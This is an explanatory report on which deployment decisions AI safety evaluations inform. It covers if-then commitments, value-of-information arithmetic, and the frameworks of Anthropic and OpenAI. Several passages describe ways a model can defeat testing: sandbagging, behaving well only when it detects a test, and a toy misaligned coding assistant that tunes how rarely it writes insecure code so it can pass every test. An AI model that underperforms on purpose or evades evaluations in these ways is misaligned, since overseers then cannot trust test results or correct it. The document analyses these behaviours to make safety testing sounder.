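# Which deployment decisions do AI safety evaluations inform?

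## How safety tests are supposed to lead to decisions

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is about as capable as the best existing models, or more capable. Companies that build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hardened computer network. Many of these companies have also published policies promising to act on the results. In principle, a company learns from the tests how dangerous a model could be and uses that to decide whether to keep training it, whether to release it, what protections to put around it and who may use it.

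The models that count as "frontier" change over time. In the definition that sixteen companies signed in 2024, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), frontier models are highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Anthropic's Claude 2 was a frontier model in 2023 but would fall far short now.

An evaluation is a planned test of a model. For example, OpenAI has asked a model troubleshooting questions about virology and compared its answers with those of medical professionals, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. A capability threshold describes a level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger protection. One of OpenAI's thresholds is the ability to give a novice with basic technical training enough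 help to create a known biological or chemical threat. The research non-profit METR quotes this threshold in the December 2025 version of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse requests for help with weapons. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the report on testing and safeguards that a developer publishes with a release. In its system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, OpenAI said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

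A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it does about them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Companies deal with everyday harms, such as biased or abusive output, mostly through other policies.

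### What the tests measure and what the companies decide

A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do without its safeguards. Testers often use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a model that declines to answer a question about pathogens gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. A safeguard evaluation measures what an attacker can still get out of the model with its safeguards on. The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards as an attacker would. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, capability evaluations help identify which safeguards a model needs, and safeguard evaluations help guide decisions about deployment.

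Researchers also test behaviour, or propensity, which is what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, they test whether it cheats on a task that it can't complete honestly, or takes drastic action that nobody asked for. The Forum's taxonomy has no separate category for such tests, and the early frameworks contained little about them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required "dependable evidence" that a model at the highest risk level would not start dangerous tasks on its own initiative, but it did not specify what would count as such evidence.

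A model can produce an alarming result on one kind of test and a reassuring result on another. For example, it may know a great deal about pathogens but be useless to a terrorist if good filters block its answers. To account for this difference, OpenAI's 2023 framework called for staff to run the same evaluations on a model with and without its mitigations (OpenAI's word for safeguards), and to score each version "low", "medium", "high" or "critical". The score without mitigations would determine how tightly the company guarded the model against theft, since a thief could remove them. The score with mitigations would determine whether the company could release the model to users.

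That last question is a decision about whether to proceed, and it comes up during training as well as at release. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its score with mitigations was "medium" or lower, and would develop it further only if that score was "high" or lower. Companies also decide who gets access and which safeguards to apply, such as whether a model needs automated filters on top of refusal training. In its first policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic foresaw giving a small group of vetted cancer researchers biology abilities that it would withhold from everyone else.

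In practice these decisions overlap. OpenAI noted that restricting a model to trusted parties might itself be the mitigation that lowers the score enough to deploy. A company usually has several options between releasing a model and shelving it, and a test that doesn't help it decide whether to release may still help it choose among them.

### From a threat to a published record

Holden Karnofsky's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the clearest worked example of the whole chain. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023. His example starts with the threat that an AI model could enable many more people to attempt a chemical or biological attack. Few people know how to make these weapons, and a textbook is a poor substitute for an expert who can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and explain what went wrong.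 The threat would arise if a model could give that kind of help.

The next step is to turn the threat into a threshold, or "tripwire". The primer sets it at the point where a model could give a malicious person enough coaching to have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer promises that if a model has this ability, it will deploy the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from extracting such advice, and will store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

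Then someone has to find out whether a given model has the ability. In the ideal experiment, which nobody can run, determined people with no relevant expertise would try to build and release the weapon, some with the model and some without, and researchers would compare their success rates. Researchers can instead use a harmless stand-in for the pathogen and have novices attempt the hardest laboratory steps with and without the model. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of test a threat simulation when it covers a large part of the attack. It is slow and expensive. A bottleneck assessment is narrower. Experts name a skill that holds novices back, such as hands-on laboratory technique, and testers check whether the model supplies it. The cheapest method is to compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the company has already judged safe.

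The simpler tests are mostly useful for showing that a model is below the threshold. A model that does badly on biology questions is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model is above the threshold, because answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice through a laboratory project. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, most evaluations in use as of 2024 were of this simpler kind.

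Testers must use judgement to turn a score into a finding, and they can err in either direction. They may underrate a model because they prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or overrate it because it memorised similar problems during training. Developers therefore try to leave a margin, and Anthropic quantified its own in a 2023 document. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that a training run would have needed without later improvements in technique. It planned to test after every fourfold increase, and aimed to have its tests trigger a factor of six below the level of real concern. If a model fell just short of triggering one test, it would trigger the next after growing fourfold, with a factor of 1.5 still left before that level. This margin holds so long as ability rises smoothly with compute and the testers have set the trigger at the right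 level, but Anthropic conceded in the same document that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a model can do.

Under Anthropic's 2023 rules, when a test raised an alarm, training would continue if the stronger security for the model's weights was already in place. Otherwise, training would stop while staff checked whether the alarm was false. If it was, the company would write a better test. If it was real, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If the model had already overshot the threshold, the company would lock down the weights immediately, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

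People still have to make the decision. In 2023, OpenAI assigned the testing to a Preparedness team, which sent its reports to a Safety Advisory Group. The group made recommendations to the company's leadership, which made the decisions and could do so without the group. The board could reverse leadership's decisions.

The last step is publication, which lets outsiders check the other steps. Anthropic promised to publish model cards for significant new models, and evaluation results "where possible". The companies that signed the 2024 commitments promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. Both promises let the developer decide how much to publish.

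### Where the idea came from

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and was the first of its kind. The company credited the approach to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, now called METR, which published its own account a week later. That account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), says a developer should state which dangerous abilities its current protections can't handle, test for them, and be ready to pause if they appear before better protections do. Karnofsky's primer later named the general form the if-then commitment: if a model has ability X, then protections Y must be in place.

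Part of the appeal was political. People who expected dangerous AI within a year or two could sign the same commitment as people who never expected it, since the second group thought the condition for acting would not be met. METR recognized that the policy might make things worse if careful companies stopped and careless ones carried on. It therefore suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue in some circumstances, provided it plainly told its staff, its board and the authorities that what it was doing was no longer safe. METR also warned that researchers might not manage to build tests that catch the early signs of danger without constantly raising false alarms.

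OpenAI published its framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) calls DeepMind's thresholds Critical Capability Levels and describes "early warning evaluations" meant to give warning before a model reaches one. On 21 May, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish similar frameworks. The signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include Amazon, Meta, Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

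Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. Companies also revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4, so a promise from 2023 is evidence of what the company intended then but may not bind it today.

### Where a link can be missing

Any step between the threat and the record can fail, and some steps were missing from the start. The threat may be described wrongly. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that disagreement remained over how AI would contribute to an attack, and a model that fails a test of inventing new pathogens could still help with something that nobody tested. The threshold may have no adequate test, as with the ideal experiment above, or there may be a test but nobody has established what it measures. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members run these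 evaluations, concedes that developers often do too little to check whether a benchmark measures what they think it does.

The gap between finding and decision is harder to excuse because closing it takes no scientific breakthrough. A company only has to write down in advance which result leads to which action. DeepMind's first framework listed thresholds and mitigations but, as the Carnegie Endowment primer points out, did not match one to the other, which left the company to choose case by case. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve frameworks, found that their commitments are generally too vague for a reader to easily predict what a company will do or check afterwards whether it kept its word. A company that adopted every best practice already in use among its peers would score 54% on that assessment, three times the median. Some vagueness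 is reasonable, since a rule written before anyone has seen the model may turn out to be a bad one. But the public learns very little from a developer's published test results if the developer keeps full discretion over how to act on them.

Some companies have not published how their safety tests are supposed to lead to decisions. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index, lists six signatories of the Seoul commitments that had published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

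AI models go through many safety tests, including benchmarks, red-teaming and trials with novices, and the results fill long system cards. Yet a decision with large consequences, such as letting a company's own staff use a model before release, may have little testing behind it. A review of the published evidence should therefore establish what evidence exists for each decision and, for each test, which decisions it informs.

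## When a test result can change a decision

A test is decision-relevant when at least one of its possible results would lead the decision-maker to choose a different option. If a company is going to put strict safeguards on its next model whatever the tests show, the tests can't affect that choice, even if they are careful and the results are alarming.

The idea is much older than AI. In 1884 the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce worked out the average profit from predicting tornadoes, setting the gains from correct warnings against the cost of false ones, as Böttcher and Felder recount in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (2025). The engineer Ronald Howard developed a general version, value-of-information theory, in 1966. In this theory, the value of a test is the difference between two expected losses, where an expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted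 by how likely each one is:

Value of a test = expected loss when choosing without it − expected loss when choosing after seeing its result

If every possible result leads to the same choice, the two losses are equal and the test has no value for that decision. If some result leads to a better choice, the test has positive value, which the decision-maker can compare with the cost of running it. This value depends on the options, how bad each outcome would be and what the decision-maker believed beforehand, so the same test can be useful to one company but not to another.

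Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, apply this theory to a firm that evaluates an AI agent it has already deployed to customers. They prove that evaluating the agent has no value, however many sessions the firm reviews, if the firm can't repair the agent or has set its repair schedule in advance. Evaluation also has no value if repairs are free and unlimited, because the firm would then fix everything anyway. The proof uses a simple model of a firm, and Zhang and Esposito did not test the result on their data, which come from an AI system that conducts job interviews.

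A test may not change a decision because its evidence is too weak to justify a different choice, or because the company would ignore even strong evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the second case, in which the results are accurate but other priorities override them, among the ways evaluation can go wrong. The arithmetic below covers the first case and assumes that the company always picks the option with the lowest expected loss.

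### How doctors decide whether to test

Medicine has developed this reasoning furthest. The prior probability is a doctor's estimate, before a test, of the chance that a patient has a disease, and the posterior probability is the estimate after the test. A test's sensitivity is the share of ill patients who test positive, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients who test negative.

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for physicians, illustrates these terms with an exercise test for coronary artery disease, which has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 85%. A patient with the disease is therefore 4.7 times as likely to test positive as one without it (70% divided by 15%), a figure called the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds of disease after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.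 A patient with a prior probability of 30% has odds of 0.43 to 1. A positive result raises them to 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%.

A man whose chest pain follows the typical pattern of angina already has a prior of 90%. A positive exercise test would raise it to 98% and a negative one would lower it to 76%. Most doctors would start treatment at well below 76%, so neither result would change whether he gets treated, even though the test is as accurate for him as for anyone else.

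*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) turned this observation into a general rule. It derives two threshold probabilities of disease from the accuracy and risks of the test and the benefits and harms of the treatment. Testing makes sense only when the patient's probability of disease is between the two thresholds. If it is below both, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and if it is above both, the doctor should treat without testing.

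### An invented release decision

The same reasoning applies to a company choosing safeguards for a new model. In this invented example, light safeguards lead to a loss of 100 units if the model is dangerous and no loss if it is harmless. Strict safeguards prevent all of the harm, but they lead to a loss of 5 units either way because they take work to build and block some legitimate users. If the chance that the model is dangerous is *p*, light safeguards have an expected loss of 100*p*, so strict safeguards are the better choice when *p* is above 5%.

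The company has a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. Before running it, the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. Without the test it would choose strict safeguards, at a cost of 5.

Suppose there are 1,000 such models, of which 100 are dangerous. The test comes out positive for 90 of the dangerous ones and for 180 of the 900 harmless ones. So 90 of the 270 models with a positive result are dangerous, or 33%, and the company keeps the strict safeguards for those 270. Of the 730 models that test negative, only 10 are dangerous, or 1.4%. That is below the break-even point, so the company switches to light safeguards for them. The total loss is 270 × 5 for the strict safeguards plus 10 × 100 for the dangerous models that tested negative, or 2,350. The expected loss per model is therefore 2.35, down from 5 without the test.

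If the company instead starts from a 50% chance of danger, 500 of the 1,000 models are dangerous. The test misses 50 of them and clears 400 of the 500 harmless ones, so a model with a negative result still has an 11% chance of being dangerous. The company chooses strict safeguards after either result, so the test can't change the decision. A company makes a precautionary classification when it chooses strict safeguards because no available test can show that a model is safe enough.

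A perfect test would still be worth 2.5 units at the 50% prior, because it would show which half of the models are harmless and don't need strict safeguards. This test isn't good enough to provide that value. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for companies choosing among AI projects, therefore treats the value of perfect information only as an upper bound and also considers what the specific experiment could reveal. For example, a trial run that records a system's errors but not its benefits has no value for estimating the benefits.

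The test can change the decision only if the prior probability of danger is between about 1.2% and 30%. A positive result multiplies the odds of danger by 4.5 (0.9 divided by 0.2), and a negative result divides them by 8 (0.8 divided by 0.1). The break-even point of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. If the prior is below 1.2%, even a positive result leaves the odds below that point, and if it is above 30%, even a negative result leaves them above it.

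| Chance of danger before the test | After a negative result | After a positive result | Best choice without the test | Expected loss saved by the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 4.3% | light | 0 |
| 3% | 0.4% | 12% | light | 1.6 |
| 5% | 0.7% | 19% | either | 3.3 |
| 10% | 1.4% | 33% | strict | 2.65 |
| 50% | 11% | 82% | strict | 0 |

Böttcher and Felder's general formulas for medical tests produce the same limits, and show that a test is most valuable when the prior is exactly at the break-even point. The cost of testing narrows the range. If this test cost 1 unit, it would be worth running only for priors between about 2.3% and 22%.

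### When the test misses dangerous models

The result in this example depends heavily on the sensitivity of 0.9. In practice, sensitivity can be reduced by refusals, bad prompting, or sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to rule out refusals and sandbagging before they read a low score as a lack of ability.

Suppose such problems lower the sensitivity to 0.5. At the 10% prior, the test misses 50 of the 100 dangerous models and still clears 720 harmless ones. A negative result then leaves a 6.5% chance of danger, which is above the break-even point, so the company should choose strict safeguards whatever the result. The test could still change the decision for priors between about 2% and 8%.

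The company does worse if it doesn't know that the sensitivity has dropped. It would keep using light safeguards after each negative result, and its expected loss would be 6.15, compared with 5 if it ran no test.

A company can estimate its test's sensitivity by running the test on a model it knows to be dangerous, called a positive control. Kaur (2026) writes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The estimate would be too high if the new model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

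*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show how much it could matter whether an AI can tell tests from real use. A coding assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it wants to write insecure code once in use. The developer runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it passes them all. If a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time, whether or not it is being tested, passing every test lowers the probability that it is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant can tell tests from real use, it will behave well in the tests, and the probability stays at 50% after it passes.

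In an intermediate case, the assistant can't tell the difference but can choose how often to misbehave. In the simplest version, its best strategy is to write insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks, which gives it a 37% chance of passing every test. A test's sensitivity in these cases depends partly on the model's strategy. Kovařík and colleagues stress that these are toy models, but the asymmetry they describe should hold quite generally. A high score remains good evidence of ability even when a low score is worthless, because a model can hide an ability it has but can't display one it lacks.

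Kaur also gives a formula for how strong a reassuring result must be. Its likelihood ratio must be at most 1 / (*L* × prior odds), where *L* is the loss from wrongly releasing a dangerous model divided by the loss from unnecessary caution. In the invented example, the extra loss is 95 for a wrongly reassuring result and 5 for a false alarm, so *L* is 19. With prior odds of 1 to 9, the likelihood ratio must be 0.47 or lower. The original test meets this threshold with a ratio of 0.125, but the version with a sensitivity of 0.5 has a ratio of 0.625 and does not.

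The formula is useful for judging real benchmarks such as AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts that ask for harmful content. Suppose a dangerous model would respond harmfully to 1% of such prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%. A clean run, with no harmful responses to any of the 520 prompts, then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, which is easily low enough to change the decision in the invented example. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same clean run shouldn't change anyone's mind. Kaur's calculation treats the prompts as independent, but many benchmark prompts are variations on a template, which makes a clean run even weaker evidence.

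### Valid, accurate and newsworthy tests

People often praise an evaluation for being valid, accurate or striking. None of these is the same as being decision-relevant.

An evaluation is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. A valid test may still be irrelevant to a decision, like the exercise test for the man with typical angina. A test can also be relevant when its validity is doubtful. Biology questions are a poor measure of a model's skill at coaching a novice, but if the company was undecided, a very low score may be enough to settle its decision.

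A test's relevance depends on the decision it informs as well as on its accuracy. In the invented example, the accurate test is useless at a prior of 50%, while the version that misses half of all dangerous models has some value at 5%. This affects where a company should spend its testing budget. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which is about making language model evaluations cheaper, proposes moving effort from questions with precise answers to those that remain uncertain, which is sensible if the aim is to learn as much as possible about a model. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), which estimates the value of further checks on models in safety-critical engineering, recommends concentrating checks where they would most improve decisions, which may not be where uncertainty is greatest. In one scenario, with 100 radiographs showing a particular defect, further checking was worth at most £5,107.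 In another, it was worth nothing, even though the model was imperfect, because no likely finding would have led to a better strategy.

A newsworthy result may leave the decision unchanged. At the 10% prior, a positive result more than triples the estimated chance of danger, to 33%, but the company was going to use strict safeguards anyway. Only a negative result changes its decision, so all of the test's value comes from that result. When the prior is below the break-even point, only a positive result can change what the company does.

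A test can also produce striking results because it flags dangerous and acceptable models alike. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-teaming procedure extracts harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and also from 90% of acceptable ones. The success rate would look impressive, but neither success nor failure would help anyone tell the two kinds of model apart.

### Reassuring results, later models and weak tests

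A test may be relevant to a decision even when, as often happens, the company finds nothing alarming and releases the model as planned. At a prior of 3%, the company in the example would choose light safeguards if it ran no test. Only a positive result would reverse that choice, and the test is worth running because there is about a 22% chance of getting one. A test's relevance therefore depends on what the company would have done after each possible result.

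When a company publishes a reassuring test result, outsiders can't tell whether it would have released the model regardless. The best evidence is a decision rule, a statement made in advance of which finding leads to which action. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators to specify which decisions depend on a test before they build it. They also want everyone to agree on the danger level at the design stage, since disputes do more damage once the results are in. A rule doesn't prove that the company would have followed it, but without one outsiders have little to check.

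A result that comes too late or is too weak to change a decision about the current model may still matter for the next one. The company with the 50% prior, for example, will use strict safeguards either way, but a positive result might persuade it to start building better filters for the model's successor. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of how firms adopt AI, similarly values trial projects by how much they are expected to improve a later deployment decision.

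This opens a loophole, since someone can say almost any test will be useful one day. The claim has value only if the person making it can name the later decision and the result that would change it. The evidence also has to remain valid until that decision. Zhang and Esposito estimated that after about five weeks, unexplained drift in their interviewing agent's reliability could be as large as the biggest change they had seen from a software update. Their estimate is imprecise and concerns a single commercial product, but it is a reason to be wary of relying on old results for a system that keeps changing.

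Several weak tests may change a decision together even if none of them would alone. With the 10% prior and the test with a sensitivity of 0.5, one negative result leaves a 6.5% chance of danger, which is too high for light safeguards. If a second test of the same quality is also negative, the chance falls to 4.2%, which is below the break-even point. Of every 1,000 models, 25 of the 100 dangerous ones pass both tests, along with 576 harmless ones. The pair of tests lowers the expected loss from 5 to about 4.5, so a company that judged each test separately would wrongly reject both.

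But this calculation assumes that the tests fail independently. If a dangerous model passes the first test because it recognised that it was being tested, it will probably pass the second for the same reason, and the second result adds almost no information. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* warns that doctors seldom check this assumption when they combine results. The assumption seems particularly risky for AI evaluations, because the same staff often prompt the same model in similar ways across all the tests.

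### What the simple model leaves out

The example treats the losses as known, but people disagree about them. With the 10% prior and the original test unchanged, the result can change the decision if the loss from releasing a dangerous model with light safeguards is between 15 and 365 units. Someone who puts that loss at 1,000 will want strict safeguards after either result. Two people can therefore agree about what a test measures and how well, and still disagree about whether it is worth running. The answer also depends on whose losses are counted, since the company bears much of the cost of strict safeguards while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

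*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that there is no consensus in medicine either on the best way to set the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile. That probability varies with how individual doctors and patients weigh risks and benefits. The uncertainty is far greater for AI. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to express companies' capability thresholds as expected harm, which they calculated by multiplying the number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the damage it does. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate of $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and supplied many of the other numbers themselves for illustration. They found too little evidence to propose a figure for biological weapons.

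The prior is just as hard to estimate. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes doctors' estimates as largely guesswork, even though doctors have records of earlier patients, and nobody has such records for a thousand similar frontier models.

Real companies also have more than two options, which can make a weak test useful again. Suppose the company can restrict access to vetted users, which costs 2 units and lets through a fifth of the harm. Restricted access is then the best choice when the chance of danger is between 2.5% and 15%. At the 10% prior, the test with a sensitivity of 0.5 can now change the decision, because the company restricts access after a negative result and applies strict safeguards after a positive one. The original test also becomes useful at the 50% prior, because a negative result lowers the chance of danger to 11%. Anterola and colleagues represent a similar range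 of options by multiplying the expected harm by a factor that is 1 for a model open to the public through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access and potentially higher for a model whose weights anyone can download.

Finally, the example has one test and one decision, whereas companies test and decide repeatedly, and some of their decisions are easy to reverse. In a worked case about a fictional robot maker, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) replaces the question of whether to deploy with whether to keep investing in safety controls, which managers can revisit later. A company can reasonably act on weaker evidence if it can undo a mistake quickly, as it can with a model on its own servers but not with weights that others have downloaded.

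Developers may also be tempted to repeat a test until it gives the answer they want. If a test has a sensitivity of 0.9 and each run is independent, a dangerous model has a 27% chance of passing at least one of three runs. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that allows repeated testing without this bias. After each trial, the method calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next session will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The developer can check the limit as often as it likes and stop when the limit falls below a level chosen in advance, without weakening the statistical guarantee. The guarantee requires the tests to resemble real use, or to differ from it in known ways. The level the developer chooses should depend on how much harm a failure could do. A one-in-a-thousand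 chance of a new kind of failure may be acceptable if the failures are broken web pages, but much too high if one of them could be a biological attack.

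## What the published policies say must be decided

Any public decision rules should be in the companies' frontier safety frameworks. The current versions date from July 2026 at Anthropic, April 2025 at OpenAI and April 2026 at Google DeepMind. In them, each company describes the abilities that would call for more protection and names who makes the final decision. Very few of the rules commit a company to a specific action if a test gives a specific result, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both dropped some that did.

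### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has four capability thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and skill at subterfuge to commit sabotage with irreversible consequences. The last covers the automation of research, especially AI research.

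Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, though Anthropic can still restrict a model because it is good at hacking. The missing threshold looks odd now, since OpenAI first put a model in its highest category in September 2026 because of the model's hacking ability.

For each threshold, Anthropic sets out its own plan and a separate recommendation for the whole industry. At the lower weapons threshold, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, which include automated filters, exemptions for trusted users, security controls, and payments to outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. It recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that neither using the model nor stealing its weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

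Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it. It is even more cautious about what it can promise alone at the higher thresholds, where the recommendations are more demanding. It argues that if one developer paused to build better protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

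This is the biggest change from version 2.2, which was in force until February 2026. That version committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain scenarios that depend on competitors, and says it would strongly consider pausing in others. It may now only have to explain why it is continuing after a test result that would have required it to stop under version 2.2.

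Anthropic also concedes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks for a convincing argument based on whatever evidence is available, and admits that developers may disagree widely about what is convincing. It would prefer that third parties, ideally backed by governments, judge the arguments.

Anthropic had begun to move away from named tests in October 2024. Version 2.0 of its policy replaced the first version's prespecified evaluations and sixfold safety margin with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or signal danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

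The first policy's rules were precise enough that Anthropic (2026) could list on its policy page where it had fallen short of them in the first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests left out basic methods of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk.

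The revised policy doubled the interval between evaluation rounds to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Both changes were defensible, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody could estimate the margin with much confidence. But it is much harder to tell whether a company has made a strong enough argument than whether an evaluation was three days late.

Anthropic now sets out its overall judgement in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with each release. In each report it must describe the evidence about its models, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains, and explain whether it believes the benefits justify that risk. Each report covers all models publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internally used models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than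 models in an earlier report.

Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also do so within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of those two kinds. Anthropic makes these comparisons itself, and it can publish the analysis of an internal model after staff have started using it. It also promises to discuss in each Risk Report whether its decisions about internal use since the previous report still appear reasonable. This is a useful check, but it happens after the decisions have been made.

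Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must also approve the decision only if Anthropic's case for proceeding depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

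Outside checks are limited too. Anthropic must commission an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust can also request a review. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether it made good decisions.

### OpenAI

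OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is closer to a set of if-then rules. It has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, while a Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat.

OpenAI sets formal thresholds only for abilities that it judges to meet five conditions, one of which is that it can measure them. It places others, such as resisting shutdown or helping to make a nuclear weapon, in a separate group for further research. Helping to make a nuclear weapon is in that group partly because studying it fully requires access to classified information.

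The High level affects different decisions in different areas. A model that is High in biology needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it to outsiders. A model that is High in cybersecurity needs those too, as well as safeguards against its own misaligned behaviour before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. A High rating in self-improvement requires only tighter security. If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three areas, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be adequate.

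To decide whether a model has reached a level, staff first run automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level, but the framework doesn't give the scores. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, then reviews the results and anything that affects how to interpret them. It can decide whether the model has reached the level or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts.

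If every score is below its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model is not High or Critical and recommend no further action. If any score is above its threshold, the group still has to weigh all the evidence before reaching a conclusion. The automated tests in this framework therefore serve mainly to rule out the High and Critical levels.

Before release, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For each way the harm could happen, staff identify safeguards, a method for measuring how well each one works, and a level of effectiveness it must reach. The framework gives illustrative examples of such measures, not a checklist, including how much effort red-teamers need to get past the safeguards and how quickly staff fix a known weakness. The advisory group then recommends deployment, asks for more testing, or suggests different safeguards or conditions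 of release. It also considers whether other companies have already released similar models, and with what protections.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives no number for how small a risk must be to count as sufficiently small. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique written soon after the 2025 version appeared, welcomes the clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objects that OpenAI doesn't commit to any level of assurance about the safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism seems right about the published text. OpenAI may well set demanding targets internally, but outsiders can't hold it to targets they haven't seen.

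The 2023 rule, which required a score of "medium" or lower with safeguards on, was easier to check. In the 2025 version, OpenAI calls this method flawed and replaces it with a separate assessment of each safeguard. It also drops the "low" and "medium" ratings, which it says played no part in how it applied the framework. Fortune (2025) reported the change as a willingness to release models that OpenAI considers high-risk. That report is accurate but omits that "high" now describes the model's ability before safeguards, whereas the 2023 limit applied to the score after them. The two rules therefore can't be compared directly, and a model rated "high" under the new rule might have met the old limit with its safeguards on.

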